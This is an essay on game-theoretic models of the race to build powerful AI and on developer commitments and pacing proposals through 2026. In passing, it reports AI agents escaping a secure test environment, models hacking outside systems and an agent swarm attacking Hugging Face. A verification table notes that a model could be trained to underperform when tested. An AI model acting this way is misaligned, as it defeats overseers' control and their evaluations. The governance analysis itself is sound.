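In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, regardless of the losers' precautions, and otherwise causes a disaster.

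A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it also adds a risk *ε* of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, at

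*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at complete safety if this is more than 1. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50%, though both teams would do better if both were completely safe.

Suppose everyone's capability is public, *e* is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. The runner-up can win only by taking 0.3 less precaution than the leader. If the leader's safety level is 0.3, the runner-up would have to give up all precautions to catch up, which would gain it nothing. If the leader were any safer, the runner-up could profitably undercut it. The leader therefore settles at 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

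The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to *μ* = 2 and shows the chance of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the danger rises with the number of teams, the enmity between them, and how much they know about where they stand. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is just behind, has a reason to cut its precautions, while a team that can't tell where it stands sets them for the average case.

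There are exceptions. At *μ* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.5, two teams that know only their own capability have a 78% chance of disaster, compared with 67% if all capabilities are public. Extra teams can also make disaster slightly less likely when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams merge, share discoveries and build trust, and that funders prefer lines of research in which cutting corners gains little. Their result about information is not a reason to keep precautions secret. It concerns what teams know about one another's capability, and the teams in the model choose only once, so none can slow down in response to a rival that has slowed down.

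### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, but that depends on the payoffs. Suppose they are these:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 4*p* from slowing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from racing. A should slow if *p* is at least two thirds, and the game is a stag hunt. If the lone racer gets 5 instead of 3, the expected payoff from racing becomes 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* at any probability. A should then race whatever B does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

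The two games call for different policies. In the stag hunt, developers need assurance that the others are slowing, which inspections or early notice of large training runs could provide. An agreement would not strictly need penalties, because no developer gains by breaking it while the others keep to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, assurance does not help, because a developer that is certain its rival will slow still gets 5 by racing and 4 by slowing. The payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty for racing. A penalty of more than 1 turns the game into a stag hunt, and a penalty of more than 2 makes slowing the better choice whatever the rival does.

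*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, derives the payoffs from the chance of disaster, *q*. If nobody builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every field), nothing changes. A side that builds it alone gains *W* if it stays under control, and loses *D* if it doesn't. Building alone is therefore worse than a mutual pause when

*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*)

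The game is a stag hunt if *q* exceeds a threshold, which is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. It is a stag hunt because a side whose rival is building faces the danger anyway and may as well try to win. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race.

Each side acts on its own estimate of *q*, the danger from its own AI. A developer that considers itself unusually careful may see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, while its more worried rival sees a stag hunt.

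Developers' public statements don't show which game they are in. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as saying they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Players in both games prefer slowing together to racing together, so this preference doesn't show what either company would do if it could race alone.

### What makes cooperation likelier

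Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identify five factors that favour cooperation between developers. One is trust, which is *p* in the stag hunt above. The other four are changes to the payoffs:

| Factor | What changes | Payoff in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Slowing together is worth more | 4 becomes 5 |
| Low exposure | Slowing alone costs less | 0 becomes 1 |
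| Low advantage | Racing alone gains less | 3 becomes 2 |
| Shared downside | Racing together is worse | 2 becomes 1 |

Any one of these changes lowers the trust a developer needs from two thirds to one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, only a larger shared upside or a smaller advantage can make mutual slowing stable. Exposure and shared downside matter only when another developer is racing, so changing them can't stop a developer from racing ahead of rivals it expects to slow down.

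Companies could cooperate in this sense by agreeing on a minimum of testing, and still compete on everything else. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, haven't raced to the bottom on safety. The explanation they find most plausible is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. These pressures are weaker in AI, where buyers can't easily judge how safe a system is and lawmakers struggle to keep up with the technology.

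Companies sometimes regulate themselves, with mixed results. US nuclear operators set up an organisation that inspects plants and spreads good practice, and it has a better reputation than a similar programme in the chemical industry. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because the nuclear scheme has the backing of a government regulator that can impose sanctions.

### When regulation helps and when it does harm

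*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who imitate whoever does best. Unsafe developers work *s* times as fast as safe ones but lose everything with probability *q*. When the prize is large and can be won soon, the outcome depends on two conditions.

Two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe ones also share it and get it *s* times as fast, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − *q*. Developers as a group therefore do better with safety if (1 − *q*)*s* is less than 1. For safety to spread by imitation, it has to pass a harder test. If half the developers are unsafe, an unsafe developer beats the safe ones and ties with the rest, so it wins three times as much as a safe one before counting its speed. Safety spreads only if 3(1 − *q*)*s* is less than 1. When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, this gives three ranges:

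| Risk from unsafe work | Better for developers as a group | What spreads | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | None |

If the prize is far off, everyday profits matter more than winning, and safe strategies often prevail without regulation. In some of these cases, developers would do better if someone encouraged them to take more risks.

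In this model, it is best to leave developers alone even at a 33% risk, because welfare is measured by the developers' own average payoff and the worst outcome is the loss of their gains. A disaster that killed bystanders would justify enforcement at far lower risks. The result is more relevant to ordinary product failures, where a regulator can do harm by treating every shortcut as dangerous.

A regulator also may not know which range applies until the technology is in wide use. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) therefore studies a scheme in which developers can promise each other to work safely, and only those who break the promise are penalized. Developers who don't promise can take risks openly, but the others then have no reason to avoid risks when competing with them. In simulations, the scheme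 produced more safe behavior in the middle range than punishment alone, without suppressing useful risk-taking when the risk was low. It still needs someone to detect broken promises and impose the penalty.

### Safety research that buys speed

Better safety techniques may not reduce the risk of disaster in every game the developers could be in. Suppose a company accepts a 10% risk of disaster for a certain level of performance, and a discovery halves that risk. The company can keep the same performance with a 5% risk, or build a more powerful system and keep the risk at 10%. Competition pushes it towards the second choice. Economists call this risk compensation, and it also occurs when drivers go faster because they are wearing seat belts.

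Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes an interactive version of a model of this trade-off by Robert Trager and colleagues. In the model, competition can cancel out the whole benefit of a safety discovery. Small discoveries help most when companies are already pushing performance as far as they practically can, because those companies can't use the extra safety to go faster. If companies have been holding back for safety's sake, they can speed up after a discovery, so only large improvements are sure to help. Total risk can even rise after a discovery, but Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice.

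### Races between states

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, model two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. The country that gets it first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

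(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

For example, let *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, so that the left side is 2. If both countries keep the normal pace, each expects 6. If *c* is 1, a country that accelerates alone expects 7, so it accelerates. If *c* is 3, accelerating alone yields an expected 5, and the game becomes a stag hunt in which a country needs to be at least two-thirds sure that the other will keep the normal pace before doing so itself.

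Repeating the game can help cooperation even when *c* is 1, but the game ends once AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues show that if countries pick one pace and stick to it, the normal pace can be stable as long as its payoff before AGI arrives is sufficiently higher than the payoff from accelerating alone. With a 10% chance of AGI in each round, the necessary difference in this example is 0.11 per round. With a 50% chance, it is 1, nine times as much. Cooperation is therefore harder to start when both sides think AGI is near.

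Countries are rarely equal, so *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one can be ahead. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and the catastrophe can be worse than losing. Both countries pause if they both fear catastrophe enough, and both race if neither does. Mutual racing is most likely when they are nearly level. Between these two outcomes, they may face a stag hunt, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does, or the leader may pause while the follower races in the hope of overtaking. A smaller prize for winning makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

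Other researchers start from similar assumptions but disagree about how much hope there is for cooperation. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, as advocates of racing believe, then a race to build it threatens states' survival, because it could lead to war between great powers or loss of control over the AI. States that put survival first should therefore prefer mutual restraint if they can trust each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a model in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, and repeated play makes the outcome worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries.

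### Watching a rival and responding

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed as they go, as real developers can, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, and it ends both firms' profits. Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year if both firms raced, and by 6% if both kept pace with safety research. Both firms would then do better by keeping pace if racing brought a chance of disaster above roughly 4% a year, even if they cared only about profits.

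Fudenberg and Koh study equilibria in which firms' choices depend only on their current positions. When the danger is low, racing is the only such equilibrium. When it is moderate, racing and keeping pace are both equilibria, and when it is high, racing no longer is. Faster safety research and more patient firms favour restraint. Secrecy discourages it, because a firm that can hide its best systems for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

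Information therefore has the opposite effect here from the one Armstrong and colleagues found, because a firm that sees its rival slow down can slow down too. In *Racing to Ruin*, however, stopping is permanent and each firm learns of the other's stop only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, both may race until disaster is certain. If each firm only moderately trusts the other to be rational, faster detection can at first make things worse, since each is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes safe only once detection is faster still.

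People respond to their rivals in such games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose between safe steps and unsafe steps that were 1.5 times as long. Unsafe steps raised a player's own risk of losing everything, up to a maximum set at 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, and their general taste for risk didn't predict their choices. They were more likely to play unsafe after the other player had done so, and also when they were falling behind. The tests of these last two patterns weren't planned in advance, so the results should be replicated before anyone relies on them heavily. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier language models adopt more extreme policies than people in the same game.

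### Objections to the race framing

"Race" may be the wrong word for competition between AI developers. Companies that arrive second can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait for clearer rules, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. The competition may also have no end, with companies continually trying to stay ahead. Askell and colleagues argue that companies would still have a reason to hurry if the gap between them were small. But an endless race is a repeated game, which leaves more room for reciprocity than a one-time race. Rivalry is also only part of the incentive to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates it from developers' impatience and from their neglect of the danger they impose on others, so a developer with no rivals might still go too fast.

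Talk of a race can also help cause one. In the stag hunt above, a developer should slow if it is 70% sure that its rival will too, but race if it is only 60% sure, so a few alarming speeches could change its choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that its benefits may be smaller than its supporters believe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the dangers harder. Avoiding the word would not remove the incentives, though, and if the game is a prisoner's dilemma, racing remains the better choice.

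Another argument accepts that developers will race and concludes that the most careful one should win. Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives this some support, since a leader can take more precautions without being overtaken as its lead grows. But a lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to take those precautions, and trying to build one may make rivals hurry. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidising the more safety-conscious developer doesn't reliably improve safety unless it is much more safety-conscious than its competitors, and any developer can claim to meet that condition. A cautious leader also can't ensure that the developers behind it are careful, and a 2020 survey counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries.

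Slowing down also does harm, such as delaying medical treatments. One reader of the LessWrong essay pointed out that fast progress could let an individual leader live far longer instead of dying of old age. Adding this harm to the essay's formula as *K* raises the threshold to (*W* + *K*)/(*W* + *D*). Suppose disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and the harm from a pause is half as large as the benefit of winning. The threshold then rises from 10% to 15%. The harm from delay therefore weakens the case for a pause, but a disaster that is bad enough and likely enough still outweighs it. Some critics also warn that government limits on AI development could protect established companies from competition.

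Finally, a company's founders, investors and employees want different things, so it is not a single rational player. The people in the race experiment also didn't calculate as the theory assumes. Askell and colleagues treat companies as purely profit-seeking to study a bad case, and think other motives usually favour caution. They also warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. Treating a state as a single player may be less safe than treating a company as one. Abraham and colleagues assume that each country decides how fast its companies go, but a government that wants to slow down may be unable to make its companies do so.

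## What AI developers have agreed, broken and attempted since 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight promises to the White House. They would test their models for dangers, protect them from theft and tell the public what the models could and couldn't do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. None of the promises limited how fast a company could develop AI, so the companies could keep all eight and still race one another.

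### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues checked whether the 16 signatories had kept their promises. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company lets only relevant staff handle its models' weights, and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, with an average of 54%. On protecting weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

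A company could score low without breaking its promises, since only one of the eight was about publishing anything, and a company with good security has reasons not to describe it. Some companies that scored zero on model weight security hardly develop models of their own. High scores also don't prove much. One question was whether the company advances AI safety research, to which almost any large developer could answer yes, and public documents seldom show what a company would have done without the promise.

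The six highest-scoring developers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI companies. Membership may have encouraged them to keep their promises, but large companies also have more staff to write reports.

The White House had set up no way to monitor the promises. Reputation sustains cooperation only if others learn how someone behaved, and here they had to rely on the companies' own accounts. Wang and colleagues recommend that future promises include exact criteria for keeping them, and that companies publish what they have done, for example after six months. When the first companies signed, the political economist Victor Menaldo told NPR (2023) that established firms could game such arrangements to their own benefit while newcomers had no say.

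At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies went further and promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't sufficiently reduce its risks, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. China's Zhipu AI also signed, so such a promise can include companies on both sides of the US-China rivalry. But each company was to publish its own account of how it would measure the risks.

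### From stopping alone to slowing together

Anthropic had made a similar promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, saying it would stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge to stop unilaterally. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It instead promised regular reports on the risks of its models.

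In both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, a player who expects the others to race does better by racing too, so the argument is sound if Anthropic was right about its rivals. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, and its pledge was never binding, because it could change its own policy at any time.

In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if other developers verifiably did the same. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* says the company wanted every developer, itself included, to be ready for a coordinated slowdown if models began to build their own successors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls Anthropic's 4 June report on AI that helps to build AI arguably the most important development in the company's dealings with Washington.

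If two parties will each slow down only if the other does, they can both slow down or both race without either breaking its word. To move from racing to slowing down, they need someone who can confirm what each is doing. The US government was an awkward candidate for that role because, at about the same time, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, citing national security concerns that it didn't define.

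In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. They said the tools for pacing automated AI research didn't exist, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but the statement didn't bind any of their employers.

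John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because it would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Common knowledge matters in a stag hunt, where each player's choice depends on whether they trust the other.

### Nine hours in September

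Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up AI development, which he feared could outrun people's ability to control it. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, and thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents that behaved just as badly might be able to take over the entire internet.

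By pacing he meant that companies would keep training models but take long enough to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense to him, because models were then too weak for anyone to learn much from the extra time. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

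His plan has three steps, and each needs the consent of more parties than the one before:

- Each developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support to be legal.
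- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Dario Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington. An hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m., though Hassabis added that the details needed working through.

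Nobody named a speed or a starting date, and the statements are weak evidence on their own, because a developer that hoped to race ahead alone could have said the same. Altman had also just announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. That is somewhat better evidence, because OpenAI was giving something up, but by the end of the month it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

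David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that the proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks opposed a slowdown, but his challenge was a fair test of the companies' sincerity.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted much of Amodei's warning about commercial pressure but asked why the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. If every company slows by the same amount, the leader stays ahead, and Amodei promised time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Musk endorsed the plan although he had less to gain from keeping the companies in their current positions. This is slight evidence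 against the suspicion that the plan suited only the leader, but his endorsement did not commit him to anything.

### The cartel objection

Six days after the essay, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed on 12 September to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, which would leave subscribers with less for their money. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

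Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, adds that the complaint traces the coordination to the employees' July statement. The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, fears that AI "could kill us all" if the most powerful companies decide by private agreement how safe it must be.

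The defendants can reply that publicly agreeing with an essay isn't the kind of agreement that price-fixing law requires, since nobody set a limit that anyone could keep or break. That defence weakens as the cooperation becomes more effective, because a working slowdown, like a cartel, needs a specific limit, a way to catch cheats and a penalty.

The two differ in who gains, because a slowdown might protect customers and everyone else from a disaster. US courts have been unreceptive to this kind of argument. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that competitive bidding among its members would endanger the public.

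Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations that officials wouldn't have to join. Altman answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start. A Department of Justice promise not to prosecute would be of limited use because private customers could still sue, so a dependable exemption would have to come from Congress.

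Developers can avoid the legal problem by pausing on their own. On 26 September Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time, after its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. A developer that has lost control of its agents has its own reasons to pause, since it may be liable for what they do. Such a pause doesn't require trust in rivals, but it doesn't reassure them either, because the developer can resume training whenever it considers the fault fixed.

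### The White House accord

Trump at first rejected the calls for a slowdown and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". But on 29 September he invited the companies to the White House, where six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). The six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which sells chips to much of the industry. All but xAI had also signed the 2023 promises.

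Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its terms. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and afterwards. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and companies should make sure that their models don't break into other systems.
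- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though it says that turning these measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves.

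The main advance over 2023 is that someone outside the company is to check whether the safeguards work. The same parties also meet regularly, which gives each a chance to respond to how the others have behaved. But the accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores it and contains no call to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Sacks was satisfied that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

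OpenAI presented new products on the same day, including more independent AI assistants. During Altman's speech, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. The accord's first two layers depend on such internal warnings, so the accord relies heavily on the outside evaluator and the board.

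*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a compulsory pause and a ban on the most advanced systems.

### Evaluators with employee access

Anthropic started on the first step of Amodei's plan before the accord existed. On 18 September, it announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would examine its models from inside the company. Each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. In October, METR began receiving access like an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Altman had promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators too.

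An on-site evaluator can watch a model being developed, follow the decisions about it and talk to the staff. But Anthropic admits that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them. It wants evaluators to own no shares in the company they examine, but other financial interests can also bias them. Accenture, for example, earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Unlike Törbel's pasture official, who gained by catching offenders, an evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill may lose by doing so.

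METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits of such access. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the acceleration that Amodei wants to pace. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might have helped other developers go faster.

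Japan faced the same difficulty in 1904, when it could have shown Russia its strength only by revealing its plans. An evaluator can ease the problem by seeing every developer's secrets and telling the others only whether each has kept its promise. METR at least had the right to say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. Rivals still have to trust METR's judgement, though. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

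### What a slowdown would have to measure

Berkowitz wondered on the day after the essay whether the companies would ever agree on what "slow" means. An agreement could limit several things, each with its own loophole:

| What the agreement limits | What inspectors would check | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | Chips, electricity and records of training runs | Split a run between sites, or find methods that need less computation |
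| Abilities of new models | Scores on tests | Keep the best model hidden, or train one that does badly on purpose when tested |
| AI's share of the research | Records of what agents and staff do | Have people approve work that agents have really done |
| Time between models | Dates of training and release | Improve a model in many small steps without calling it new |

Computation is the easiest of these to count. The total is the number of chips, times the useful operations each performs per second, times the number of seconds. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second perform about 3 × 10²⁶ in 90 days. That many chips need well over 100 megawatts of electricity, so the building that houses them is hard to hide.

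Developers can hide what happens inside the building much more easily than the building itself. They use the same kind of chips to answer customers' questions, run experiments and train models. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers for the developer to score, which from outside looks much like serving customers. Suppose a developer has a million chips and secretly diverts 5% of them. Those 50,000 chips could complete the training run in the example in 180 days, so inspectors would have to account for more than 95% of the chips' activity to notice. They would also need to know about every chip the developer rents from others. Scientific American notes that the size of the infrastructure complicates any attempt to monitor a slowdown.

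A limit on computation also goes out of date. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, after two years the same limit allows a model that would once have needed four times as much computation. A limit on abilities avoids this problem, but inspectors can test only the models they know about. No one can measure how fast a company would have moved without the agreement, so an ordinary delay could be mistaken for restraint.

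Verification can still help without being perfect. In the stag hunt between developers, each needs to be two-thirds sure that the other will slow down. Suppose A starts out 50% sure of B, and inspectors would catch hidden training half the time but never accuse an honest developer. If they find nothing, A's confidence rises to

0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

which is just enough. If A starts out only 25% sure, inspectors would have to catch five out of six violations. In the prisoner's dilemma, inspections have to be backed by a penalty. If inspectors catch one violation in five, the penalty must be more than five times the gain from cheating, and neither the 2023 promises nor the accord contains any penalty at all.

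### The limit set by China

No Chinese developer took part in the exchange of 12 September or signed the accord. Sacks and others objected that if American companies slow down, adversaries without such qualms will catch up. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote that democracies can safely slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, and that Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed more.

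If American developers were six months ahead and slowed to half speed while Chinese developers kept their current pace, the lead would shrink by half a month every month and last a year. At 80% of full speed, it would last two and a half years. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers partly copy American models, because slower American progress would leave them less to copy. It would shrink faster if Chinese developers are already speeding up by using AI in their own research.

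An agreement with China would remove this limit. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the forms of agreement in Amodei's essay, from the easiest to the hardest. Governments could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. Or they could limit how fast AI improves itself. Amodei argues that a country gives up little by going "only somewhat fast" instead of extremely fast, and compares this to treaties that capped the number of nuclear missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

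Missiles are easier to count than training runs, however. A speed limit that keeps the United States ahead also has the same drawback for China that, according to Karpf, Anthropic's plan has for its rivals. Amodei also wants to keep restricting exports of advanced technology to China. This may lengthen the American lead, and so the time available for safety work, but it gives China less reason to believe that the United States wants restraint for its own sake.

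The known results by November were modest. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack in a crisis, but it doesn't limit how fast either side develops AI.

### From the accord to December

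Developers kept releasing new models after the accord. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra set new records on reasoning tests the same month. This doesn't prove that the companies ignored what they had said, since developers may have done much of the training before September and Amodei had never proposed to stop releasing models. But no developer had announced a limit that would show whether it had slowed down.

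In the second part of his essay, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. A law could impose the penalties that the accord lacks, and it would also bind companies that hadn't signed anything. He said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the principles voluntarily. He still considered a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, but he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, which is again a condition that only Anthropic can judge.

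Amodei also described how one company's good behaviour might spread without a law. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This pressure works through reputation, and it can succeed when skilled staff are scarce and the practice requires little sacrifice. It is weaker when the practice is a delay that could make a company fall behind its competitors, and the evidence for it comes from Amodei, who has an interest in the claim.

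Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that only a select group of companies would know how the US government planned to vet advanced models before release. Secrecy may make the tests harder to cheat, but customers and rivals can't hold a company to a standard they haven't seen.

Close rivals can coordinate, as Anthropic and OpenAI did on 5 December when they announced in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they set an earlier date, the first half of 2027, for their own move to newer encryption standards.

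Several things made this easier than a slowdown. Both companies rely on a secure internet, so neither wanted attackers to learn the methods. They announced the discovery together, so they shared the credit and neither had to fear that the other would publish first. If one had published its method anyway, the other would have known within hours, while a secret training run could go unnoticed for months. Keeping quiet about the weaknesses also didn't require either company to delay its next model.
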